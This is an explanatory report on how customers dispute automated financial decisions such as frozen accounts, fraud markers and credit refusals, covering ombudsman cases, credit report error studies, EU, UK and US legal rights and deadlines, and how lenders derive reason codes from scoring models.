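# Appeals and human review of automated financial decisions: correcting errors and using disputes to improve the model

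## How automated financial decisions go wrong and how customers challenge them

Banks, lenders, payment firms and credit bureaus (companies that keep records of how people repay their debts) use software to grant loans, screen payments and look for fraud. An automated decision is one that software makes about a customer without meaningful human involvement. Customers don't notice most of these decisions, because the payment goes through or the card arrives. An adverse decision denies the customer something, such as a loan, a payment, the use of an account, or a refund for a payment she reports as fraud. If she believes that the decision, or a record behind it, is wrong, she can dispute it by telling the firm. The firm may then offer human review, in which an employee with the power to change the outcome takes the case. Some disputes end with the mistake corrected, while in others the employee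 only repeats the system's answer. The result often depends on the kind of mistake and on who could have noticed it.

### A frozen salary account

The Financial Ombudsman Service decides complaints by British customers against financial firms. Its decision *DRN-4836080* concerns Ms C, who received her wages in a current account at HSBC. On 27 December 2023 the bank came to suspect that somebody else had opened the account in her name, and it blocked both that account and her savings. The decision does not record whether software or an employee raised the suspicion. In another case, according to the service's *DRN-5385511*, TSB's automated fraud detection system flagged a £700 transfer to a friend whom the customer had never paid before, and blocked the customer's online payments. Ordinary salary payments and state benefits were among the triggers for account freezes that the complaints site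 Resolver identified in an analysis described in Which?'s *Why banks are freezing accounts* (2021).

Customers can't dispute a decision until they know about it, and Ms C found out by accident. She was abroad visiting family when she went online to check whether her wages had arrived and found herself locked out. She first disputed the block by phone. HSBC failed to call her back and asked her to bring identification to a branch, which she did on 4 January, the day she got home. Staff told her the block would be lifted within four to seven days. They also said they could find no trace of her salary, so she had to ask her employer, who confirmed sending it.

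Human review began only on 16 January and took about two days. HSBC never explained the twelve days before that. The bank decided in Ms C's favour, lifted the block on 18 January and paid her £125 in total for the trouble. Later, an investigator at the ombudsman service, and then an ombudsman, told HSBC to add simple interest at 8% a year on the money she had been unable to use. That comes to about £19 on savings of around £4,000 over 22 days. Ms C, who had borrowed from friends to get by, called the interest petty.

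The last stage is to repair the system by changing whatever raised the false suspicion and doing a look-back, which is a search of past decisions for other customers affected in the same way. The ombudsman ordered neither in Ms C's case.

Any of these stages can fail while the others work. Monzo finished its checks on one customer within a day, but a system error kept restrictions on her account for four more weeks while staff assured her that it was back to normal. The Financial Ombudsman Service awarded her £200 (*DRN-6033900*). In another case, the review itself went wrong (*DRN-4895816*). HSBC held a customer's redundancy payment of £27,708.90, heard his explanation, investigated further and sent the money back to his former employer, who did not pay him again. The bank later accepted its mistake, and the ombudsman ordered it to pay him the full sum.

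### From data to a score, and from a score to a decision

A credit score is based on a credit report, which is a credit bureau's file on a person's accounts, late payments and debts in collection. The firms that supply this data are called furnishers. In the United States, roughly 30,000 furnishers send data to three national bureaus, which hold files on about 200 million people, according to the *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. A statistical model built from the histories of past borrowers turns the file into a number that represents the risk of lending to that person. The widely used FICO scale runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk.

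The lender then sets a cut-off. The FTC's *Third Interim Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the FACT Act* (2008) gave 760 as a score then widely used for the most favourable terms. With such a cut-off, applicants at 759 and 761 get different offers although the model rates them almost alike. A false entry that lowers a score by two points can therefore deny one applicant the best terms, while an entry that lowers it by 25 points makes no difference to another applicant whose score stays in the same band.

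Fraud filters assess payments in the same way that lending systems assess borrowers. Some apply fixed rules, such as holding any first payment to a new recipient above a certain amount. Others combine many signals into a risk score and hold any payment that scores above a cut-off. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman has published part of a call in which an HSBC agent told a customer that the bank's system had rated her payment high risk because it was large and she had never paid into that account before.

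A false positive is a legitimate payment or customer that the system marks as risky. Because fraud is rare, even a good filter produces many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, and that a filter stops 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It catches 900 frauds and holds 9,990 honest payments, about eleven for every fraud it catches. A stricter cut-off catches more fraud but also holds more honest payments. No setting removes both errors, so a firm needs a quick way to release legitimate payments and customers it has stopped. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has criticised freezes that last for weeks on false positives, as PaymentsJournal's *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB* reported, and recommended that banks notify customers automatically.

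AI is now common in financial services. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 57% of the financial firms it covered used AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, though these figures appear to include pilot projects. In Britain, 75% of the 118 firms surveyed for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) were using AI of some kind. How much the software decides alone is harder to establish. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, which covers the same survey, reports that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous.

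Those are the firms' own descriptions, so they deserve some caution. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* reports that one bank first said it did not use AI to enforce account closures. After reporters presented compliance documents describing its automated screening, the bank then said that algorithms were involved but a person always had the final say.

### The kinds of error

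The simplest error is a false entry in the data. Starling Bank recorded a fraud marker against a customer at Cifas, a British fraud database, after he received a payment that turned out to come from a fraud. An investigator concluded that Starling had too little evidence of his complicity to justify the marker, and the bank agreed to remove it. By then, a company in the financial sector had checked Cifas and withdrawn a job offer worth £25,100 a year, which is how he learnt of the marker, some months after the payment. In *DRN-6011194*, the Financial Ombudsman Service awarded him £4,167 for lost earnings and £700 for distress, and told Starling to check every other fraud database to which it might have sent the entry.

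Sometimes an entry in a credit file is accurate but belongs to somebody else. Bureaus assemble files by matching names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers, but the numbers are often missing or mistyped. The FTC explains that a bureau will therefore accept a Social Security number that does not match if the other details match strongly enough. If the cut-off for a match is too generous, two people's records end up in one file, which the trade calls a mixed file. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, lists mixed files in NCLC (2026) alongside debts run up by identity thieves and living people the bureaus have marked as dead.

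A rule or cut-off can also be badly set, so that correct data leads to a wrong decision. In 2024, while HSBC was reviewing the account of a customer called Ms G, it told her she could still withdraw her salary at a branch. When her second salary payment from her employer arrived, the bank sent it back, and said this was probably because the payment was not an established one. The ombudsman in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5174166* thought this was an error, because the employer was a well-known firm and had paid her before, but he awarded nothing more, for reasons he kept confidential. A badly set rule affects everyone who meets its condition, as happened with a fraud filter at Bank of America.

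Models can also misjudge customers with unusual circumstances. A model estimates risk from people with similar records, and for these customers there may be few such people, or the wrong ones. Mrs W, in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4863346*, believed that HSBC had blocked her accounts because her mother had transferred £20,000 into one of them. A model may not have been involved, but her case shows that the remedy can fail to suit such customers too. HSBC told her that she could withdraw only salary or benefits, and she was self-employed, so she had neither.

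Finally, a firm can follow sensible rules on the information it has and still harm an innocent person. In July 2025 another bank warned HSBC that two payments into a customer's account were linked to a scam. HSBC restricted the account from that day until 4 September, when it cleared him. The scam claim had been withdrawn in the meantime, but HSBC had no record of that. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5904837* rejected his complaint because the bank had reason to act, had let him draw his earnings, and had waited weeks for evidence that he already held. Another bank, Kroo, restricted an account over a flagged payment. *DRN-6048841* rejected that complaint too, because Kroo's suspicion was genuine even though it "proved to be incorrect". An ombudsman asks whether the firm behaved fairly given what it knew. A rejected complaint is therefore poor evidence that the original suspicion was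 right, and anyone who counts such complaints as correct decisions will undercount false positives.

### What the customer can see

Customers know their own lives and very little about the system. Firms have the opposite problem.

| Kind of error | What the customer can see | What only the firm can see |
|---|---|---|
| False entry in the data | The entry, once she gets a copy of the record | Which of its decisions relied on the entry |
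| Two people's records mixed | Accounts she never opened | The matching rule that joined the files |
| Badly set rule or cut-off | Her own refusal or block | The threshold, and how many honest customers fall on the wrong side of it |
| Unusual customer misjudged | The innocent reason for the unusual behaviour | Which signals raised the score |
| Rules followed, innocent person harmed | That she did nothing wrong | The alert that led to the block |

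Even the middle column depends on the customer knowing that a decision has occurred and being able to get the record. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5750606*, a Santander customer complained that the bank would not tell him its thresholds or what about his payment had caused concern. The man who lost his redundancy payment never learnt HSBC's reasons, although the ombudsman did. AlgorithmWatch's reporters could not establish whether an algorithm was responsible for the account closures they investigated.

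Disputes are thus a reasonable way to find false entries and mixed files, which customers can often recognise on sight, but a weak way to find a bad cut-off. One person's refusal looks the same whether the cut-off is sensible or absurd, so the fault appears only when somebody compares many cases. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) draw the same distinction from Australian administrative law, where individuals can appeal against a government decision while bodies such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigate faults that no single appeal would reveal. They suggest that audits may be a better way to find such faults in algorithms. They also ask whether a firm that lets an algorithm carry out the review would simply get the same decision again.

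### Two meanings of recourse

Lawyers and computer scientists use the word "recourse" to mean different things. In its everyday and legal sense, it means a way to challenge a decision and get a remedy. Lyons and colleagues break this down into notice, a statement of reasons, a review and some form of redress. They ask whether a person should be able to contest only the output of a decision, or also the input data, the decision rules and the model's training data. The law allows people to challenge only some financial decisions in this way.

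In machine learning, recourse usually means telling a refused applicant what she could change to be accepted next time. This is done with a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest or easiest change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if her card balance had been £2,000 lower. Producing such an explanation doesn't require examining the model's internal workings. But the advice takes the data and the model as given and leaves the applicant to make the change. That may be useful to someone who really does owe too much, but it can be perverse when a credit file includes another person's records, since "settle the debt in collection" would mean paying a stranger's bill. The explanation can still help that applicant as evidence, because it identifies a debt she never had and so shows her what to dispute. Advice about future applications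 does little for a customer whose wages are in a frozen account.

### How often credit reports are wrong

Individual cases cannot show how common errors are. The FTC tried to measure the error rate in American credit reports using a representative sample. Congress received the study in December 2012, and the FTC (2013) announced the results the following February.

The researchers drew a list of 174,680 people from the three bureaus' databases and recruited 1,001 of them. In pilot studies, people with low scores had been less likely to take part and more likely to have errors, so the researchers sent them proportionally more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25. Each participant reviewed all three of their credit reports by telephone with a trained associate. If a participant found a mistake in information used to calculate a FICO score, the associate drafted a dispute letter and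 the participant mailed it to the bureau, as any other customer would. At least eight weeks later, the researchers drew the reports again and FICO recalculated the scores.

Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) disputed something in their credit reports. A bureau changed at least one report for 206 of them, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of one in five participants. Scores changed for 129 people, nearly always upwards, and by fewer than 20 points in more than half of those cases. The rise moved 52 people, about one in twenty participants, into a better risk tier, where they might have been offered a cheaper car loan.

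The FTC counted an error as confirmed when the bureau altered the report, so the count depends on the bureau's judgment of its own records. It leaves out mistakes that the bureau wrongly refused to fix and mistakes that participants failed to spot. Fifty-six people got no change, and another 109 got only some of the changes they asked for. A year later the researchers interviewed 121 people who still had unchanged items. Thirty-seven now accepted that the bureau had been right. Of the 84 who did not, half planned to drop the matter. Most corrections lasted. The researchers drew new reports for 202 people whose reports had been corrected, and a deleted item had reappeared for two of them.

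The error rate also depends on what a study counts. An industry-funded study from 2011 found a lower rate than the FTC did, partly because it counted credit reports, while the FTC counted people, who each have three reports.

These figures are historical. After the study, the bureaus changed the system they use to pass disputes to furnishers, so a lender now receives the customer's supporting documents along with the complaint. NCLC was still citing the one-in-five figure in June 2026, alongside a more recent count of 5 million people who complained to the CFPB about the three bureaus in 2025. That count cannot replace a sample because people who complain select themselves. Some of them are mistaken, and some people with a false entry never complain because they have never looked at their report.

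## Which decisions the law opens to challenge, and the deadlines

A customer's rights depend on what the firm decided and where she lives. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, they often also depend on whether software made the decision alone. American law mostly doesn't make that distinction. It sets separate duties for refused credit, credit reports and payment errors, and some decisions fall under none of them.

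Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on legal authorisation, the customer's protection depends on the safeguards in the authorising law.

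Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The new articles let firms make most significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In return, a firm must give the customer information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

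### Refused credit

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by Article 22. But lenders often buy their scores from a credit bureau, and then each company can tell a customer who challenges a refusal to contact the other. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit bureau involved.

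A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the lending decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score, because it had not made the decision, and that the lender would be unable to explain it, because it had not calculated the score.

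The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that a bureau's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as quoted by the National Law Review. The ruling came in December 2023, more than five years after OQ complained to the regional data protection authority in October 2018. The case then had to return to the German court, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves national judges to decide the dispute.

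On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that a person subject to an automated credit assessment must receive an explanation that allows her to understand and challenge it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit*.

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers in the EU should also have rights under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which covers consumer credit but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, she can ask for a clear explanation, give her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The word "involves" means that these rights apply even if an employee took part. If the lender turns her down, it must tell her without delay and inform her of the automated processing, her right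 to human assessment and how to contest the decision. Article 18, which contains these rights, does not set a number of days for completing the review.

Lenders owe these duties under national law, so a customer's rights depend on whether her country has transposed the directive (written it into its own legislation). The deadline for governments was 20 November 2025. By early 2026, Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*, a tracker of regulatory changes, listed France and Slovakia as having fully transposed it. Chambers reported that Malta's financial regulator published its planned changes on the day of the deadline. If a country is late, a customer generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private lender.

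The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who build and use the software. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so they must meet requirements such as human oversight, but it exempts systems used to detect financial fraud from that category. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had postponed the high-risk duties, with those for credit scoring now due to apply from 2 December 2027.

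A British applicant can use the four safeguards if software alone refused her application, but not if an employee was meaningfully involved. The lender must respond within one month of her request, according to *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The lender can take two further months if the request is complex or she has made several, but it must tell her why within the first month. Apart from these safeguards, British consumers generally have no right to reasons for a rejected application, Sargeant writes in *Mind the Gap*, a summary of her article on explaining credit decisions.

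In the United States, a credit applicant has a right to reasons for a refusal but no general right of appeal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, a lender must notify her of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau that supplied the report, and she can get a free copy. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider the application. In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance that a lender must give the reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to explain. That duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain if the CFPB withdrew the guidance.

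Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, would have gone further by letting people appeal certain adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025 state legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026, so the original text is a poor guide to what a lender in Colorado must do today.

### Entries in credit files

A person has the right to have her credit file corrected whether or not software made a decision about her. Under the EU and UK versions of the GDPR, she can ask any firm, including a lender, a credit bureau or a fraud database such as Cifas, to correct inaccurate data it holds about her. The firm has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for a complex request.

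In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets customers dispute an entry with the bureau or the furnisher. A bureau that receives a dispute must pass it to the furnisher within five business days and normally finish its reinvestigation within 30 days. It can take up to 15 more days if the customer sends further relevant information during that time. It must then correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify, and send the customer the results within five business days of finishing.

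Correcting a credit report does not automatically reverse a refusal that relied on it. An American who gets a stranger's debt removed from her report can apply again, but the lender has no general duty to reopen the old application. The EU's consumer credit directive goes further by letting an applicant in France ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal.

### Disputed payments

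Disputes about money leaving an account have the shortest deadlines. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers, including debit card payments. A customer should report an error within 60 days of the bank sending the statement on which it first appears. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate and decide. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it gives the customer provisional credit within those 10 business days, meaning it returns money to the account while it investigates.

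The limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases in shops, transfers initiated abroad, and transfers made within 30 days of the first deposit into a new account. New accounts also have a longer initial period of 20 business days. Once the bank finishes investigating, it must correct any error within one business day and report the result to the customer within three. If the debit card for a new account is cloned, the customer could therefore wait 20 business days for provisional credit and about three months for a final answer.

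Under EU and UK payment rules, if a customer reports a payment she did not authorise, the provider must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them to the authorities. She must notify the provider without undue delay and no later than 13 months after the payment. A separate UK scheme covers many bank transfers that scammers tricked customers into making. The bank must reimburse a valid claim within five business days, or within 35 at most if it pauses that period to gather information.

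These refund rules don't help a customer whose legitimate payment the bank has stopped. Unless another law forbids the disclosure, a bank in the EU or UK that refuses a payment must tell the customer by the end of the next business day and, if possible, give its reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. British banks can delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the customer. In the US, Regulation E has no similar procedure for a legitimate payment that a bank refuses to make.

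### Frozen and closed accounts

Account freezes fall under the general rules on automated decisions, if any rule covers them. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK regulator, the ICO, says that an automated decision to freeze a bank account over suspected fraud "can be" a significant decision, because it affects the customer's finances and may cause trouble elsewhere in her life. If so, she would have the four safeguards and an answer within a month.

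A month is a long time to go without wages, yet HSBC would have comfortably met the one-month limit if it had applied to Ms C's frozen salary account. The limit also covers only the firm's response to her request, so it does not require the bank to release any money in the meantime.

EU law may protect such a customer even less. According to the GDPR's preamble, a law may authorise software to monitor for fraud. If a bank relies on such a law, Article 22 does not itself guarantee the customer human intervention, although that law must contain suitable safeguards. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not protect her either, because the Act exempts fraud detection from them.

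The largest recent penalty under Article 22 was against the ride-hailing company Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority considered the temporary suspensions serious enough to fall under the ban because drivers lost income while suspended.

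A bank that freezes an account holding someone's wages should take notice of the fine, but it is not yet a secure precedent because Uber has appealed. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company called the fine disproportionate and said it had ended both practices by 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, so enforcement was slow here too.

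Under a separate British rule, a bank or other payment provider that closes an open-ended account must generally give the customer 90 days' notice and a specific written explanation if the contract was made since 28 April 2026. The exceptions, which include suspected serious crime, cover many of the closures that a fraud system would prompt. Customers with older contracts keep the previous minimum of two months' notice, which is also the EU minimum.

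US federal law gives customers no general right to an explanation or a review when a bank freezes or closes their account. If the bank relied on a report from a company that tracks people's banking history, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to notify the customer, who can dispute the report.

The table lists the main rights and time limits. Rights marked "solely automated" do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

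| Decision | Where | What the customer may demand | From whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit refusal | EU | Explanation, a chance to give her view, review | Lender | Notice of refusal without delay; no fixed number of days for the review |
| Credit refusal | UK, solely automated | Information, representations, human intervention, a way to contest | Lender | One month from her request, plus two if complex |
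| Credit refusal | US | Specific principal reasons | Lender | Notice within 30 days of a completed application; reasons in it or on request |
| Credit-file entry | EU and UK | Correction of inaccurate data | Bureau, lender or fraud database | One month, plus two if complex |
| Credit-file entry | US | Reinvestigation, then correction or deletion | Bureau or furnisher | 30 days, up to 45 in some cases |
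| Unauthorised payment | EU and UK | Refund | Bank or payment firm | End of the next business day, unless it suspects her of fraud |
| Unauthorised payment | US | Investigation, with provisional credit if it runs on | Bank | 10 business days, or 45 or 90 days with provisional credit |
| Payment the bank refuses to make | EU and UK | Notice and, if possible, reasons | Bank or payment firm | End of the next business day |
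| Frozen account | UK, solely automated | The same four safeguards as for credit | Bank | One month from her request, plus two if complex |
| Frozen account | EU, solely automated | Human intervention, unless a law authorised the decision and provides other safeguards | Bank | One month from her request, plus two if complex |
| Closed account | UK, contracts since 28 April 2026 | Notice and specific reasons, with exceptions for suspected crime | Bank or payment firm | 90 days before closure |
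| Frozen or closed account | US | Notice if the bank relied on a consumer report | Bank | No general deadline for a review |

### Nigeria and Hong Kong

Other countries have adopted the European approach. Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 requires firms to let people obtain human intervention, express their views and contest significant decisions that software has made alone. Nairametrics reports that Nigeria's data protection regulator has named lending as a particular concern.

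Hong Kong has so far only opened a discussion. In 2026 its banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, published a paper on AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of steps for a bank with little supervision. In Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a summary of her response to the paper, graduate student Kerry Thornhill writes that the authority proposes telling customers about the use of agents and giving them access to human help and review. These are preliminary views and create no new obligations.

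Thornhill's response includes an invented example that shows an ambiguity in most of the rights described so far. Mei Lau applies for a loan that requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. She earns HK$24,000 in salary and HK$6,000 from a continuing contract for services. In one version, the agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and refuses the loan. An employee then reads her statements and withdraws the reason for refusal. In the other version, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes income from any contract that can be ended with less than 90 days' notice, and hers requires only 30. Mei accepts those facts but asks why the rule counts such income as zero.

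A right to human review clearly covers the misread payments. It may not entitle Mei to a justification of the rule, because a bank could check the sum, confirm the refusal and say it has reviewed the decision. Thornhill recommends separately recording whether the bank has answered the customer's objection and whether the refusal stands. Her example shows why that would be useful, though she has not tested the procedure with banks or customers.

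### When a human step removes the customer's rights

Rules that apply only to solely automated decisions give lenders a reason to claim that employees properly consider each decision even when they don't. The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which the customer can request afterwards. If the involvement is meaningful, the rules don't apply, and the customer loses the right to intervention. A British lender that has an employee properly consider each refusal therefore doesn't have to offer the applicant a second review under these rules.

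The ICO's draft guidance rules out the simplest version of this tactic. The employee must be able to change the outcome and must be involved in every decision that the firm wants to treat as human. Checking a sample is not enough, because nobody reviews the rest. Designing the system does not count either, because that happens before any decision about a particular customer. The Act itself requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

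European rulings are similar. The CJEU noted that a poor SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets this to mean that a score still falls under Article 22 when bank employees nearly always follow it. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the Dutch authority found no meaningful human involvement in the suspensions in the Uber case.

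Proving whether an employee meaningfully reviewed a decision is difficult. Suppose an employee approves 300 refusals in an eight-hour day. That leaves 96 seconds for each, which may be enough for an application with one obvious problem but far too little for a disputed income. The applicant sees only the refusal, while the firm holds the records of who opened her file and for how long. The ICO wants firms to record what the employee did, which would help a regulator that asked for the record. Firms' own descriptions of their decisions are a weak substitute for such records. If firms are as reluctant to call a decision solely automated as they were to call their AI fully autonomous in the Bank of England's survey, few customers will hear about the four safeguards.

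Sargeant argues that the British wording encourages token oversight because the Act leaves "meaningful" undefined. Ministers can decide by regulation which arrangements count, so they could make token oversight harder or easier. She also cites research in which human oversight reinforced automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a system's output with too little checking. If she is right, even a person who sincerely tries to check the system's decision may end up accepting it, and the customer may then have fewer rights to challenge it.

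A second, less discussed boundary concerns simple rules set by people. The ICO thinks a system that applies such a rule may not be making a decision of its own. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and programs its system to reject the others. A bank might say the same of a fraud filter that holds every first payment above £1,000, although a customer's rent is just as late whether a fixed rule or a risk score stopped the payment. The comparison is doubtful because the filter, unlike the card rule, uses the customer's payment history, but the draft does not cover this case.

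The guidance could still change. The ICO, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, published the draft on 31 March and closed its consultation in May. The final version is planned for winter 2026, according to *Technology*, the ICO's list of planned guidance. On 13 November the regulator still described the guidance as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its report on online advertising. It must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. That code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

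### A right to reasons, or lighter rules

Sargeant proposes a technology-neutral right to reasons for adverse credit decisions, based on the American notices. A lender would owe the same explanation whether an employee, a model or both had refused the loan. Lenders would therefore gain nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, and applicants could use the right without first finding out how the lender makes its decisions. Sargeant also expects the right to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know in advance that they must explain their decisions.

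The EU's consumer credit directive covers any assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person signs off on the result, but not purely human assessments. Article 86 of the AI Act similarly gives people a right to an explanation when a significant decision relies on a high-risk system, even if a person made the final choice.

The American example also shows the limits of the proposal. An applicant may learn that the lender rejected her because of a debt in collection, but the lender can still refuse to consider her objection that the debt is someone else's, leaving her to dispute it with the credit bureau. The lender's reasons help her find the mistake, but she needs a separate right to make someone reconsider the decision. Sargeant's proposal also covers only credit. Extending it to frozen accounts would be harder because a bank that suspects fraud may have good grounds, or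 a legal duty, to disclose little.

The main argument for lighter rules is economic growth. The British government changed the law as part of a wider effort to support AI use in the economy, according to Pinsent Masons. The government called the result a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. Under the old rule, a firm had to fit each significant automated decision into one of three exceptions. It can now rely on its legitimate interests if it supplies the safeguards, as Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Mills & Reeve adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain either.

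This is a reasonable argument for letting software decide routine applications quickly, but a weaker defence of the boundary. Sargeant reports that the government conceded more automated decisions could lead to discrimination, and judged the risk proportionate to the economic benefit. Her main objection is that the strongest restrictions now apply only to sensitive data, while a model can discriminate through ordinary data, for example by using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. The new safeguards let applicants contest their own refusals, but an applicant is unlikely to see a pattern of discrimination from a single case.

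In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's own rule, Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. Mills & Reeve still described Article 22 in its existing form on 4 November 2026, and that text applies until the EU adopts a new one.

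A country can loosen its rules on automated decisions and still give people a right to reasons. Britain could let lenders refuse applicants by software alone and still require reasons for every refusal. So far it has legislated to allow the automation, but the right to an explanation depends on proof that no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

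## Telling the customer enough to find the mistake

A lender can give an applicant reasons for a refusal, as the law often requires, without telling her enough to find a mistake. If her credit file contains a stranger's debt, she can't tell from "poor credit history" that she has anything to dispute. She needs facts that she can compare with what she knows about her own life.

When software has refused a loan, the ICO's draft guidance suggests that the applicant may need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also disclose whether it profiled her and whether another company's data influenced the decision. When it announces the decision, it should tell her how to contest it. The explanation of the decision must concern her own case, so the lender can't simply repeat the general description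 of its system from its privacy notice.

If a debt that an applicant paid off in June appears as unpaid, she can tell from the date of the data whether the bureau made a mistake or the lender used data from May. If she knows the source, she knows whom to ask for a correction, and if she knows how the data affected the decision, she can judge whether a correction is worth the trouble. American rules already require some of these details. According to the Federal Reserve, the notice must include the date of the credit score, who provided it and the bureau's contact details. The lender must also say that the bureau did not make the decision and can't explain it, which should stop the applicant from asking the bureau for reasons.

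### Getting reasons out of a model

Before a lender can name the factors that counted most, it has to work them out from the model. Suppose Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, wants a loan from a lender that uses this formula:

score = 500 + (monthly income in pounds ÷ 20) − (percentage of card limit used) − (60 for each debt in collection) − (a further 30 if the applicant has a debt in collection and uses more than half her card limit)

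The lender approves anyone who scores 530 or more. Joan earns £2,100 a month and uses 70% of her card limit. Her credit file also shows one debt in collection, which belongs to somebody else. She scores 500 + 105 − 70 − 60 − 30 = 445, and the lender refuses her. Without the stranger's debt she would score 535 and get the loan.

Many lenders use ranked reason codes, which are short standard phrases listed in order of importance. One way to rank them is to replace Joan's figures, one at a time, with those of a reference customer whom the lender would approve, and note how many points she gains each time. The last column of the table shows the Shapley value, which is calculated differently.

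| Factor | Reference customer | Joan's record | Points gained by replacing this factor alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts in collection | 0 | 1 | 90 | 75 |
| Card limit used | 30% | 70% | 70 | 55 |
| Monthly income | £2,500 | £2,100 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | | 180 | 150 |

The gains add up to 180 points, but the reference customer's score of 595 is only 150 points above Joan's. The lender has counted the 30-point penalty twice, because replacing either the debt or the card use removes it. The order of the codes is still sensible. If the first one reads "debt in collection", Joan has a good chance of recognising the mistake.

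Whether applicants can find a mistake depends heavily on how the reason codes are worded. The American rules come with sample refusal forms, and one of them lists 23 standard reasons and a blank space for any other, according to JD Supra. A lender that ticks the nearest standard reason may hide the real one. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to rely solely on the unmodified checklist. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with its 2022 guidance on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A short list is easier to read, but if a model has dozens of inputs and a false entry ranks fifth, the applicant won't see it.

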